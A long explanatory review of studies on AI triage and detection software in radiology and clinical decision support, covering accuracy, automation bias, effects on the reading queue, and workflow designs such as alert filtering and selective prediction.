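Image quality could matter more than either study can show. Most of the scans that Mansuri and colleagues excluded were of poor quality, usually because the dye was badly timed. The published sensitivity therefore does not cover the patients for whom both the software and the radiologist probably do worst. *Real-World Validation of a Deep Learning AI-Based Detection Algorithm* attributes most of a dissection detector's 32 false flags to image quality, and most of its eight misses to complex cases.

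*Algorithmic Performance Consistency Across Patient Demographics and Scanner Manufacturers* compared the same dissection detector's error rates by age, sex, region and scanner maker and found only small differences. But eight misses spread over four scanner makers are too few to rule out a serious weakness on any one maker's scanners.

Results also vary between hospitals. Pedrini and colleagues list six evaluations of the same brain-bleed product, including their own, with sensitivities from 68% to 92%. Differences in patients, methods and software versions could all contribute. A hospital that adopts the product cannot assume it will perform as well as it did elsewhere.

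### Differences between vendors

*Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that compared seven commercial AI products on chest X-rays from the same 5,235 patients, 72 of whom had a visible lung cancer. The least sensitive product found 15 of these cancers and the most sensitive found 56. Specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, and the products often disagreed about which X-rays were suspicious.

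Some of this variation probably comes from where each manufacturer set its threshold. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three brain-bleed detectors, and the most sensitive also had significantly lower specificity than the others. The chest X-ray study instead attributes the variation to inherent differences between the models. Either way, a radiologist who changes hospitals or whose department changes vendor may have to learn the new product's weaknesses, and habits from the old one could mislead her.

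### Can clinicians learn the weak spots?

Radiologists learn from experience about false flags much faster than about misses. A radiologist who reads 20 scans a day would see one of the atypical dissections in the example about every four months. The software would miss about half of them, and she would overlook 30% of those misses herself. She would therefore notice about one atypical miss a year, far too few to work out that the software's sensitivity for such cases is 47%. The misses she overlooks would also make the software look better than it is.

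Radiologists who use the same product seem to disagree about it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 43% of users agreed that the detector rarely missed important bleeds. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed a fall in rejected flags, which could reflect either learning or growing deference.

A department could pool its cases and tell radiologists what the software tends to miss. If the software does badly in older patients or on blurred scans, a radiologist can recognise such a case at once and search it more carefully. If it misses thin bleeds, she cannot tell in advance which scans contain one, so she can only make a habit of checking the places where such bleeds occur. These include the folds of membrane that separate parts of the brain, where most of the fresh subdural bleeds missed by the Geneva software were found.

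Manufacturers' documents may not show whether a system's errors cluster in certain patients. Mansuri and colleagues note that the FDA summary for their lung-clot detector gives no results by clot location, clot age, patient demographics or clinical setting.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians find more of a detector's misses when they are given its sensitivity by subgroup. The nearest evidence is about general warnings, such as the experiment in which people relied less on an aid described as more fallible. However, Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite their 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Specific information might work better than general training because clinicians would know when to be suspicious, but it could also lead them to relax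 too much in every other case.

### When an update moves the weak spots

Software updates can make what clinicians have learned about a system's errors out of date. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes an update to a program that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. Radiologists in Cleveland ran both versions on scans from 110 patients. The new version found eight of ten stents (small tubes that hold an artery open), while the old one found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 453 to 289, and 18 patients moved from the moderate category to the minimal one.

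The radiologists usually preferred the old version's scores, though this does not prove those scores were more accurate. The vendor had installed the update across the whole hospital system under an FDA scheme for changes planned in advance, and the hospital could not automatically return to the old version.

Updates can also fix weaknesses. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) reports that a brain-bleed detector improved significantly over three versions as its developers used radiologists' feedback on its errors.

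An update can improve the software's average performance and still make the software and reader less safe together. Suppose it raises the dissection detector's sensitivity from 95% to 99% for typical cases but lowers it from 47% to 40% for atypical ones. Overall sensitivity rises from 85.4% to 87.2%, but the number of dissections that both the software and the radiologist miss also rises, from 1.01 to 1.09, because the update helps mostly with cases she would have caught anyway. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift.

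Errors can also shift to different patients without an update. Flanders and colleagues attribute most declines in performance to subtle changes in the input, such as a new scanner or imaging protocol, and add that some vendors do not monitor their products at each hospital.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals record clinicians' unaided diagnoses alongside the software's, count the cases that both get wrong, and repeat the audit after every major update. They suggest rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. Such an audit needs many cases. In their example, where clinicians and the model each err in 7–10% of cases, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. For the dissection detector, 20,000 scans would contain about 60 dissections, and the software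 and the radiologist would both miss only about two of them.

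## What reordering the queue does to waiting times

Reordering the queue does not by itself shorten the average wait, because the radiologist has as many scans to read as before and each takes as long. If some patients wait less, others wait longer. Even a radiologist who catches every dissection the software missed reaches those scans only when their turn comes, so human review makes the software's errors harmless only if unflagged scans don't wait too long.

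### A queue with one radiologist

Suppose one radiologist reads every scan. Each scan takes her ten minutes on average, and new scans arrive at random, on average 12.5 minutes apart, so she is busy 80% of the time. Scans still wait 40 minutes on average before she opens them, because several sometimes arrive close together.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts what happens when flagged scans go first. Mastrianni and colleagues give formulas for a radiologist who finishes her current case before turning to a flagged one. For this queue they simplify to:

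wait for flagged scans = R ÷ (1 − f)

wait for unflagged scans = R ÷ ((1 − f) × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of time she is busy (her load), and f is the share she spends on flagged scans. R is the average time a new scan waits for her to finish the current case. It is 8 minutes in this example because there is an 80% chance that she is reading when the scan arrives, and the case then takes her another ten minutes on average. Those ten minutes are as long as an average whole read because new scans are more likely to arrive during long reads than short ones.

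| Share of scans flagged | Wait if flagged (minutes) | Wait if unflagged (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 43.5 | 40 |
| 50% | 13.3 | 66.7 | 40 |
| All | 40 | – | 40 |

If the software misses an emergency, that patient's scan waits with the unflagged ones. When the software flags 10% of scans, the patient waits 3.5 minutes longer than without software, and five times as long as a flagged patient. When it flags half, the patient waits 27 minutes longer than without software.

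The dissection detector flags only 136 scans in 10,000, so on its own it would delay the dissections it misses by less than half a minute. A case missed by a single detector with few false flags therefore almost keeps its place in the queue. But ten detectors with the specificity in Aidoc's FDA file would together flag about 53% of healthy scans, which is close to the 50% row.

The radiologist could also interrupt her current case for every flagged scan. With 10% of scans flagged, these would wait less than a minute on average, and the others would wait 44.3 minutes, including the time they sit half-read. This looks like a good trade if she can resume the interrupted case without losing time or forgetting what she had already checked, as the calculation assumes.

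How much a flag helps depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. In the next table, the share of flagged scans is always 10%, and the workload varies.

| Load | Wait without software (minutes) | Wait if flagged (minutes) | Wait if unflagged (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| 95% | 190 | 10.5 | 210 |

Flagging an emergency shortens its wait by about five minutes at 50% load and three hours at 95%. An emergency that the software misses waits half a minute longer at 50% load and 20 minutes longer at 95%.

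Small changes in reading speed can affect waiting times as much as reordering the queue does. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment took about 4% longer with AI. If reading slowed by that much in the queue at 80% load, the average wait would rise from 40 minutes to about 52. If the radiologist instead read 24% faster, as the readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study did, the average wait would fall to about 12 minutes.

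In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), a study in Singapore, eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and again at least four weeks later with software that sorted the X-rays and drafted the reports. The median time per report fell from two minutes to about half a minute. The average time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. It fell in every category, including normal X-rays, which reordering alone could not have achieved.

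The 876 minutes probably include many hours when nobody was reading, since each radiologist had only about 130 X-rays. The effect of the new order is easier to see within the assisted sessions, where critical X-rays took an average of 42 minutes and normal ones 88. The study did not measure accuracy, but radiologists spent a median of 12 seconds on X-rays that the software classed as normal, which leaves little time to find anything the software missed.

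### Diseases without a detector

Flags for one disease also delay patients with other urgent diseases. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a queue of brain scans that contains three conditions. Blocked arteries show up on CT angiograms, which the researchers assumed make up 30% of the queue because they found no published figure. Subdural and subarachnoid bleeds show up on plain CT scans, which make up the rest. Each scan takes 30 minutes, and each detector has the average accuracy of 12 FDA-cleared products.

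The table shows the average waits that the formulas give for those inputs at 80% load, if all flagged scans form a single group. The researchers' own simulations show the same pattern.

| Condition | No detector (minutes) | Detector for blocked arteries (minutes) | Detectors for blocked arteries and subdural bleeds (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 33 | 38 |
| Subdural bleed | 120 | 126 | 37 |
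| Subarachnoid bleed | 120 | 126 | 140 |

The second detector cuts the wait for subdural bleeds by nearly 90 minutes and adds about 14 minutes to the wait for subarachnoid bleeds. A hospital that checked each detector only on its own disease would conclude that both had succeeded and miss the delay. Real detectors usually look for all types of brain bleed, so this example is somewhat artificial. But a patient with a dissection would be delayed in the same way at a hospital with only a lung-clot detector.

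Ranking the diseases changes little for patients whose disease has no detector. If scans flagged for a blocked artery are read before scans flagged for a bleed, patients with a blocked artery wait about four minutes less and those with a subdural bleed about one minute more. Patients with a subarachnoid bleed, which has no detector, still wait 140 minutes because unflagged scans are read last either way.

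The cutoff for flagging a scan matters more. In the simulation with only the artery detector, patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the detector wrongly flagged about 20% of the angiograms that showed no blockage. With a lower cutoff, so many false flags moved to the front of the queue that they delayed the true ones. At the 20% cutoff, patients with subdural bleeds waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without the software, and this rose to about 50 minutes as false flags increased. Lowering the cutoff on the subdural detector eventually shortened the wait for patients with subarachnoid bleeds, because the detector flagged those bleeds by mistake.

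Nobody has yet checked the model's predictions for several detectors against data from a real hospital. This would require records of every disease in the queue and of when each scan arrived and was opened. The model also assumes a single radiologist, which makes both the time saved and the delays largest. With several radiologists, both are smaller because a scan is less likely to arrive when all of them are busy.

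### Faster by day, no faster at night

An earlier version of the model, with one detector and one disease, did well when Thompson and colleagues compared its predictions with data from 11,252 lung-clot scans, taken before and after a hospital installed Aidoc's detector. The times below are for patients who had a clot, and run from the end of the scan to the first signed report.

| | Average before (minutes) | Average after (minutes) | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving (minutes) |
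|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The difference in load explains most of this. Based on the hospital's average arrival and reading times, three radiologists would have been busy about 94% of the time during working hours and about 64% at other times. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours would have reduced the time saved by the software to almost nothing, and would have shortened the wait for every patient, not only those with clots.

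The longest waits for a report shrank most. Before the detector was introduced, one clot patient in 40 waited more than seven hours during working hours. Afterwards, one in 40 waited more than about three hours and 20 minutes. The median wait fell by 13 minutes.

The study measured waits only for patients with clots, so it does not show how much longer others waited. The delay was probably tiny. The model's inputs imply that the detector flagged only about 0.5% of all examinations in the queue, so shortening the wait for each of those by 20 to 30 minutes would lengthen the wait for the others by an average of roughly ten seconds.

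There are two reasons for caution. The researchers had to exclude 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because staff had entered a completion time later than the report, and smaller errors of the same kind may remain in the rest. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, and most of the later period fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed the department's workload.

### Why other hospitals saw no gain

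Results from other studies of lung-clot detectors differ. Thompson and colleagues cite one by Batra's group that found a significant saving of 12 minutes, and one by Schmuelling's group that found a non-significant saving of seven. In a prospective study from Alabama, published in 2023, the average wait fell from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Waiting times vary so much from patient to patient that a study can easily fail to detect a saving of eight minutes.

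Results for incidental clots, which turn up on scans ordered for another reason, differ even more. The Alabama group found no significant change in 2024, whereas Topff and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. A detector can save days only if scans wait for days, as routine scans sometimes do. It can save much less time if the referring doctor already suspects an emergency and has marked the scan as urgent.

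The Alabama group also tested a brain-bleed detector, on 9,954 head scans from 2021. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that the average time to a report for scans with a bleed was 147.1 minutes before the software and 149.9 minutes with it. Radiologists' accuracy did not differ significantly (99.5% without the software and 99.2% with it). Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, or about five more false alarms per 1,000 scans without a bleed. That would fit automation bias, but the study was not randomised, and Diagnostic Imaging notes that the reviewers mainly re-examined scans on which the software and the report disagreed.

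The software in that study left the reading list in its original order and showed its flags in a separate pop-up window, which the researchers suspect slowed radiologists down. *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) compared pop-ups with reordering at a hospital in Dallas. According to Health Imaging, the pop-ups had no effect on waiting times, while moving flagged scans up the list cut the average wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes. Radiologists must choose to act on a pop-up for it to save time, but a reordered list changes what they read next unless they deliberately pick another scan.

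Flags can also come too late to shorten a scan's wait. For the typical radiologist in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, nearly all the alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The detector needs a few minutes to receive and analyse the images, and in a quiet department a radiologist may open the scan before the analysis is done.

Another possibility is that the studies measured the wrong interval. Aidoc told Radiology Business that radiologists often phone the treating doctor at once and finish the report later. Results from a Swiss emergency department provide some support for this. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* reports that after the department introduced a brain-bleed detector, the time to a finished report went from 60 minutes to 63, but the time until the radiologist told someone about a bleed fell from 70 minutes to 63, and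 from 96 to 78 during working hours. That software did not reorder the list either, so the alerts may have prompted earlier phone calls without changing how soon radiologists finished their reports.

### From a faster report to faster treatment

Patients benefit from an earlier report only if someone acts on it earlier. The best evidence that earlier reports can lead to earlier action comes from stroke, where a surgeon or radiologist may use a catheter to remove a clot from a blocked brain artery (thrombectomy).

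*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at four hospitals in the Houston area. The hospitals switched on the software one after another, in random order except that the academic centre went last. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the software and 88 minutes after. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes.

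A better reading order probably explains little of this. The software sent an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team, usually within five minutes of the scan, and the team could view the images and message each other in the same app. This let nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons prepare without waiting for one another. The researchers add that staff may have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alerts.

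Mortality fell from 31% to 13%, but an 11-minute saving is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Fewer of the patients treated after the change had a blockage of the internal carotid artery, an artery in the neck that supplies the brain, and these blockages carry a higher risk of death. The share of patients living independently after 90 days rose from 32% to 42%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

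The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so its results leave out anyone whose blockage went untreated because the software missed it. *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth, 2023) reports that the software did not significantly change how many stroke patients received a thrombectomy. There is therefore no sign of a large increase or decrease in untreated blockages.

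Non-randomised studies suggest that the messages help most when patients have to move between hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes one such study, in which a hospital network adopted the same software. Afterwards, the time from arrival to the procedure fell by 15 minutes, and transfers from outlying hospitals became 37 minutes faster. However, stroke centres constantly work to reduce these times, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

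### A faster report that changed nothing

A much larger trial found that reports came faster but patients did not get treatment sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in England. On randomly chosen days, software moved abnormal X-rays up the reading list. On the other days, radiologists still had the software, but it did not change the order.

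| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to a report differed significantly, and cancer stage at diagnosis did not change. The full results did not confirm a 2024 interim analysis, described in AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, which had suggested that prioritisation led to earlier CT scans.

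The 13-hour difference in reporting times may partly reflect the design of the trial. X-rays waited about two days for a report, so those from days with and without prioritisation probably sat in the same queue. If prioritisation was off on Monday and on on Tuesday, a flagged X-ray from Tuesday could have been reported before Monday's X-rays and delayed them. If so, part of the difference came from slower reports for patients in the comparison group.

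The 13 hours made no difference to diagnosis because patients still waited weeks for a CT scan. English guidance recommends a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but that happened for only 88 patients with prioritisation and 84 without. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

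Woznitza and colleagues also looked at the radiologist's and the software's findings on the X-rays of patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

| Radiologist's report | Software's result | Patients | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

When the radiologist reported an abnormality, patients waited only slightly longer for a cancer diagnosis if the software had classified their X-ray as normal rather than abnormal, and the difference could be due to chance. When the radiologist and the software both classified the X-ray as normal, diagnosis took more than four months longer than when both classified it as abnormal. Some of those cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray, so a careful reading might not have prevented the delay. Still, a wrong report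 can delay a diagnosis by months, much longer than the hours added by a low place in the queue.

The software and the radiologists disagreed about at least one finding on 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. The published count is 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. A flag in this trial was therefore weak evidence of an emergency, which is another reason moving flagged X-rays forward might have achieved little.

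### What half an hour is worth

Minutes matter more for an aortic dissection, which kills 1–2% of patients per hour. In the queue with one radiologist at 80% load, a flag from the dissection detector shortens the wait by about 32 minutes. If treatment also started 32 minutes earlier, and stopped the hourly risk of death, the flag would save about 0.5–1% of correctly flagged patients. The detector correctly flags 26 dissections in 10,000 scans, so it would prevent one death in roughly 36,000 to 72,000 scans.

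Missing a dissection is far more dangerous than reading the scan late. At the same hourly rates, a patient whose dissection goes undiagnosed for two days has a 38–62% chance of dying. If the software led radiologists to miss one more dissection in about 25,000 scans, the extra deaths would cancel out the benefit of earlier reading. Flags that helped radiologists find one more dissection in the same number of scans would save about as many lives as the earlier reading does.

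In an overloaded department, by contrast, a flag saves about three hours at 95% load, and radiologists would have to miss one extra dissection in about 4,400 scans to cancel out the benefit. In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because a doctor who suspects a dissection usually phones the radiologist instead of leaving the scan in the queue. The flag would then save the most time for patients whose doctors had not suspected a dissection.

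## Workflow designs that change how clinicians respond

A hospital that buys a detector can decide when radiologists see its output, who receives alerts, how strongly the alerts interrupt them, and what happens to unflagged scans, though it usually cannot make the detector more accurate. These workflow decisions affect how closely clinicians look at each case and how often they repeat the software's errors.

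### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

A hospital can hide the software's output until the radiologist has recorded her diagnosis, then alert her only if the software disagrees. She reads every scan without knowing whether the software flagged it, so an all-clear cannot make her less careful.

This design reduces the number of alerts, but if the finding is rare, nearly all the remaining alerts are false. In the dissection example, a radiologist who finds 90% of dissections on her own will already have reported 23 or 24 of the 26 that the detector correctly flags. The design removes those alerts, leaving about 110, of which only two or three point to a dissection she missed. The PPV of the alerts she receives therefore falls from 19% to about 2%, and she might start to dismiss them without looking again.

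The ratio is better for more common findings. Carey's *AI-driven triage alerts in the ED deemed 'effective safety net'* describes a French study from late 2025 in which software searched 2,336 CT scans and 119 chest X-rays from three emergency radiology centres for brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and incidental lung clots. The software raised 1.5 false alerts a day, and every five days it identified a life-threatening condition that a radiologist had missed. That is seven or eight false alerts for each missed condition it identified. On the 682 head scans, it correctly flagged 87 bleeds, raised 46 false alerts and missed 11 bleeds.

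These counts show what a safety net could catch, but not whether radiologists would change their reports after an alert. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) tested a similar step with 231 emergency physicians in Turkey. Each physician judged 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, then saw the software's marks and decided whether to order a CT scan. For X-rays with a subtle collapse, physicians first answered "no" 339 times. After seeing the correct mark, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%) but not in the other 128.

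In the same experiment, reported CT orders rose from 8.1% to 26.7% of all cases, but this is hard to interpret. The researchers counted a physician as wanting a CT scan before seeing the software's marks only if she had answered that she was unsure. About 30% of the answers also contradicted each other. The software was right about every X-ray, so the experiment did not test how physicians respond to wrong alerts. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had already reached a correct rating changed it to a wrong one about a third of the time.

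The main drawback of reading first is delay, because a flag cannot move a scan up the queue if nobody acts on it until the radiologist has finished. A hospital could use the flag to reorder the list and hide only the markers and heat maps, but radiologists would soon work out that the scans at the top are the suspicious ones. Mixing in scans that referring doctors had marked as urgent would make the order less revealing.

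### A nurse between the software and the ward

Another option is to send alerts to someone whose job is to check them. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied this at Kaiser Permanente's health system in Northern California. Every hour, software calculated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the risk reached 8%, it alerted specially trained nurses working remotely.

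A remote nurse reviewed the patient's record and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. Ward staff never saw the scores. The software raised about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. At the threshold, roughly 11 of 12 alerts would not be followed by deterioration within 12 hours, but the remote nurses reviewed them first.

The program started at 19 hospitals, one after another, between 2016 and 2019. Among patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the program was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that the program prevented about 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831).

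The nurses' filter may explain only part of the improvement. The hospitals also staffed rapid-response nurses around the clock, gave them no regular patients, and introduced standard procedures for rescue and palliative care. The order in which hospitals joined was mostly not random. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatments or monitoring that would explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Intensive care admissions also fell by 6% among patients who never reached the threshold, which suggests that care was improving for other reasons.

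Systems that alert ward staff directly have had mixed results. Escobar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which such alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths, and another study in which nurses largely ignored an automated score. A more recent trial, described by NEJM Journal Watch, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use or not use warning software that analysed nurses' records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the software and 0.95% without it. This is stronger evidence that early warnings can save lives, but the trial did not test whether it matters who receives them.

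Stanford Hospital sends each deterioration alert to both the patient's nurse and physician, who then meet and work through a checklist, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. An earlier validation at the chosen threshold found a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 20% each, so four out of five meetings would concern a patient who was not about to deteriorate, and the software would miss four out of five patients who were.

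Filtering alerts spares ward staff the false ones but can also discard correct ones. Kaiser's software had a sensitivity of 49%, so if the remote nurses passed on nine out of ten correct alerts, the ward would hear about only 44% of the patients who deteriorated. A nurse who sees only the record may miss something obvious at the bedside. Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which the researchers acknowledge many hospitals could not do.

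### Green, yellow and red warnings

A system can also interrupt clinicians only for its most serious warnings. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built such a system, called AI Consult, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinical officer finishes a section of the patient's record, the model reviews it and returns one of three colours:

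- green, a tick that means the model has no concerns
- yellow, a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red, a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried showing only red warnings, but clinicians waited in case one was still coming, so the developers added the green tick. They also raised the threshold for a red warning because the model kept flagging gaps in the patient's history that were normal for a busy clinic.

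Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians in early 2025, and the study covers 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, the pop-ups had little effect, even though clinicians had to acknowledge them. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, although clinicians in the comparison group never saw the warnings. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their share of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

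Rewarding clinicians for clearing red warnings creates a new risk, because they can clear a warning by writing more in the record without treating the patient differently. Notes did get longer, and the reviewers judged only the notes. Visits also took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

The colours also only roughly indicated which visits contained errors. The table shows how often the reviewers found an error in each part of the visit, by the model's final colour for that part.

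| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The reviewers found errors in a third of the treatment plans with a green tick, and the colours were not informative for tests. A green tick should therefore give clinicians little reassurance. However, the reviewers often disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

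*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients did better. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is compatible with a useful benefit or none. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

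An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases, so it must have objected to at least half of the partial responses. Clinicians were therefore much more likely to underuse good advice than to follow bad advice. Unlike in the earlier study, the median visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool.

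Neither study provides much evidence about rare emergencies. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her identify an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, but a few such cases would barely change the rate of treatment failure. In Korom and colleagues' safety reports, an infant with low oxygen died even though the model had produced several red warnings. This happened early in the rollout, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen, so the clinician may not have seen them.

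### Explanations and withheld predictions

Software can show the reason for its output so that clinicians can check it. The Milan experiment tested this with heat maps of the areas that influenced the AI's rating. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the heat maps roughly halved the share of wrong AI ratings that radiologists followed, to 17.8% when they saw the AI's rating before doing their own reading and 17.2% when they saw it afterwards.

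The heat maps probably helped less than these figures suggest. Every radiologist read the same 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with AI and finally with AI and heat maps, so familiarity with the images could account for some of the improvement. The researchers' adjusted estimate was also smaller, corresponding to a fall from 36% to about 24% when the AI's rating came first.

A heat map is most useful for checking a flag, since the software has no suspicious region to highlight when it misses a dissection. Such an explanation helps only if the radiologist looks at it. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, even the group of radiologists that used the image preview most often viewed it for fewer than half of the flags.

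Software can also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination of these. They had no AI predictions for the first three cases. For the other six, they saw either all of the AI's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

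The table covers the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but none of the undertreatment, so the clinicians did not simply go back to working as they had without AI. A general reluctance to treat in the later cases would not explain the difference, because it would also have reduced unnecessary treatment below its original level.

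The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed two percentage points more of the needed treatments with the AI than when working alone, while the others missed 13 points more. But the experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

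A real system would be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold. The researchers used the known diagnoses to identify every wrong prediction, but hospital software would have only its own uncertainty estimates, so clinicians would still see wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty.

A triage detector that withheld some results would create a third category of scan, neither flagged nor cleared. If radiologists responded like the clinicians in this experiment, they would miss more dissections in those scans than they would without the software. A hospital could move these scans to the front of the queue with the flagged ones, so that nobody mistook a missing result for an all-clear. This would produce more false flags, especially on busy days when many scans are blurred.

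### When nobody reads the unflagged cases

Hospitals can rule out scans by setting the threshold so low that the software flags almost every patient who might have the disease, and then not reading the rest. This removes automation bias from the unread scans, but it also means that no clinician can catch what the software missed. The FDA's rules for triage software do not allow ruling out.

*Triage with AI* estimates what this would do in breast screening, using an AI model's scores for 114,229 mammograms. The table compares two thresholds, and the higher one appears to be the threshold used in the screening study described earlier.

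| Score below which nobody reads the mammogram | Share ruled out | Cancers ruled out | Of these, caught by radiologists | Net extra misses if radiologists improve on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 121 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 0 |

The zero in the last column depends on the researchers' assumption that radiologists would find 30% more of the cancers in the mammograms they still read. The numbers fit if this means 30% of the cancers they previously missed in those mammograms. Without that improvement, the cautious threshold would cause 30 extra misses.

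An improvement of that size is possible, but expecting it is optimistic. Ruling out three-quarters of the mammograms would make cancer at most four times as common among the rest, which should make radiologists somewhat more willing to report it. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, misses fell by 60%, but the odds of cancer were 99 times higher. Radiologists would also have more time for each mammogram, though a department might instead use the saved time to reduce its backlog or its staff.

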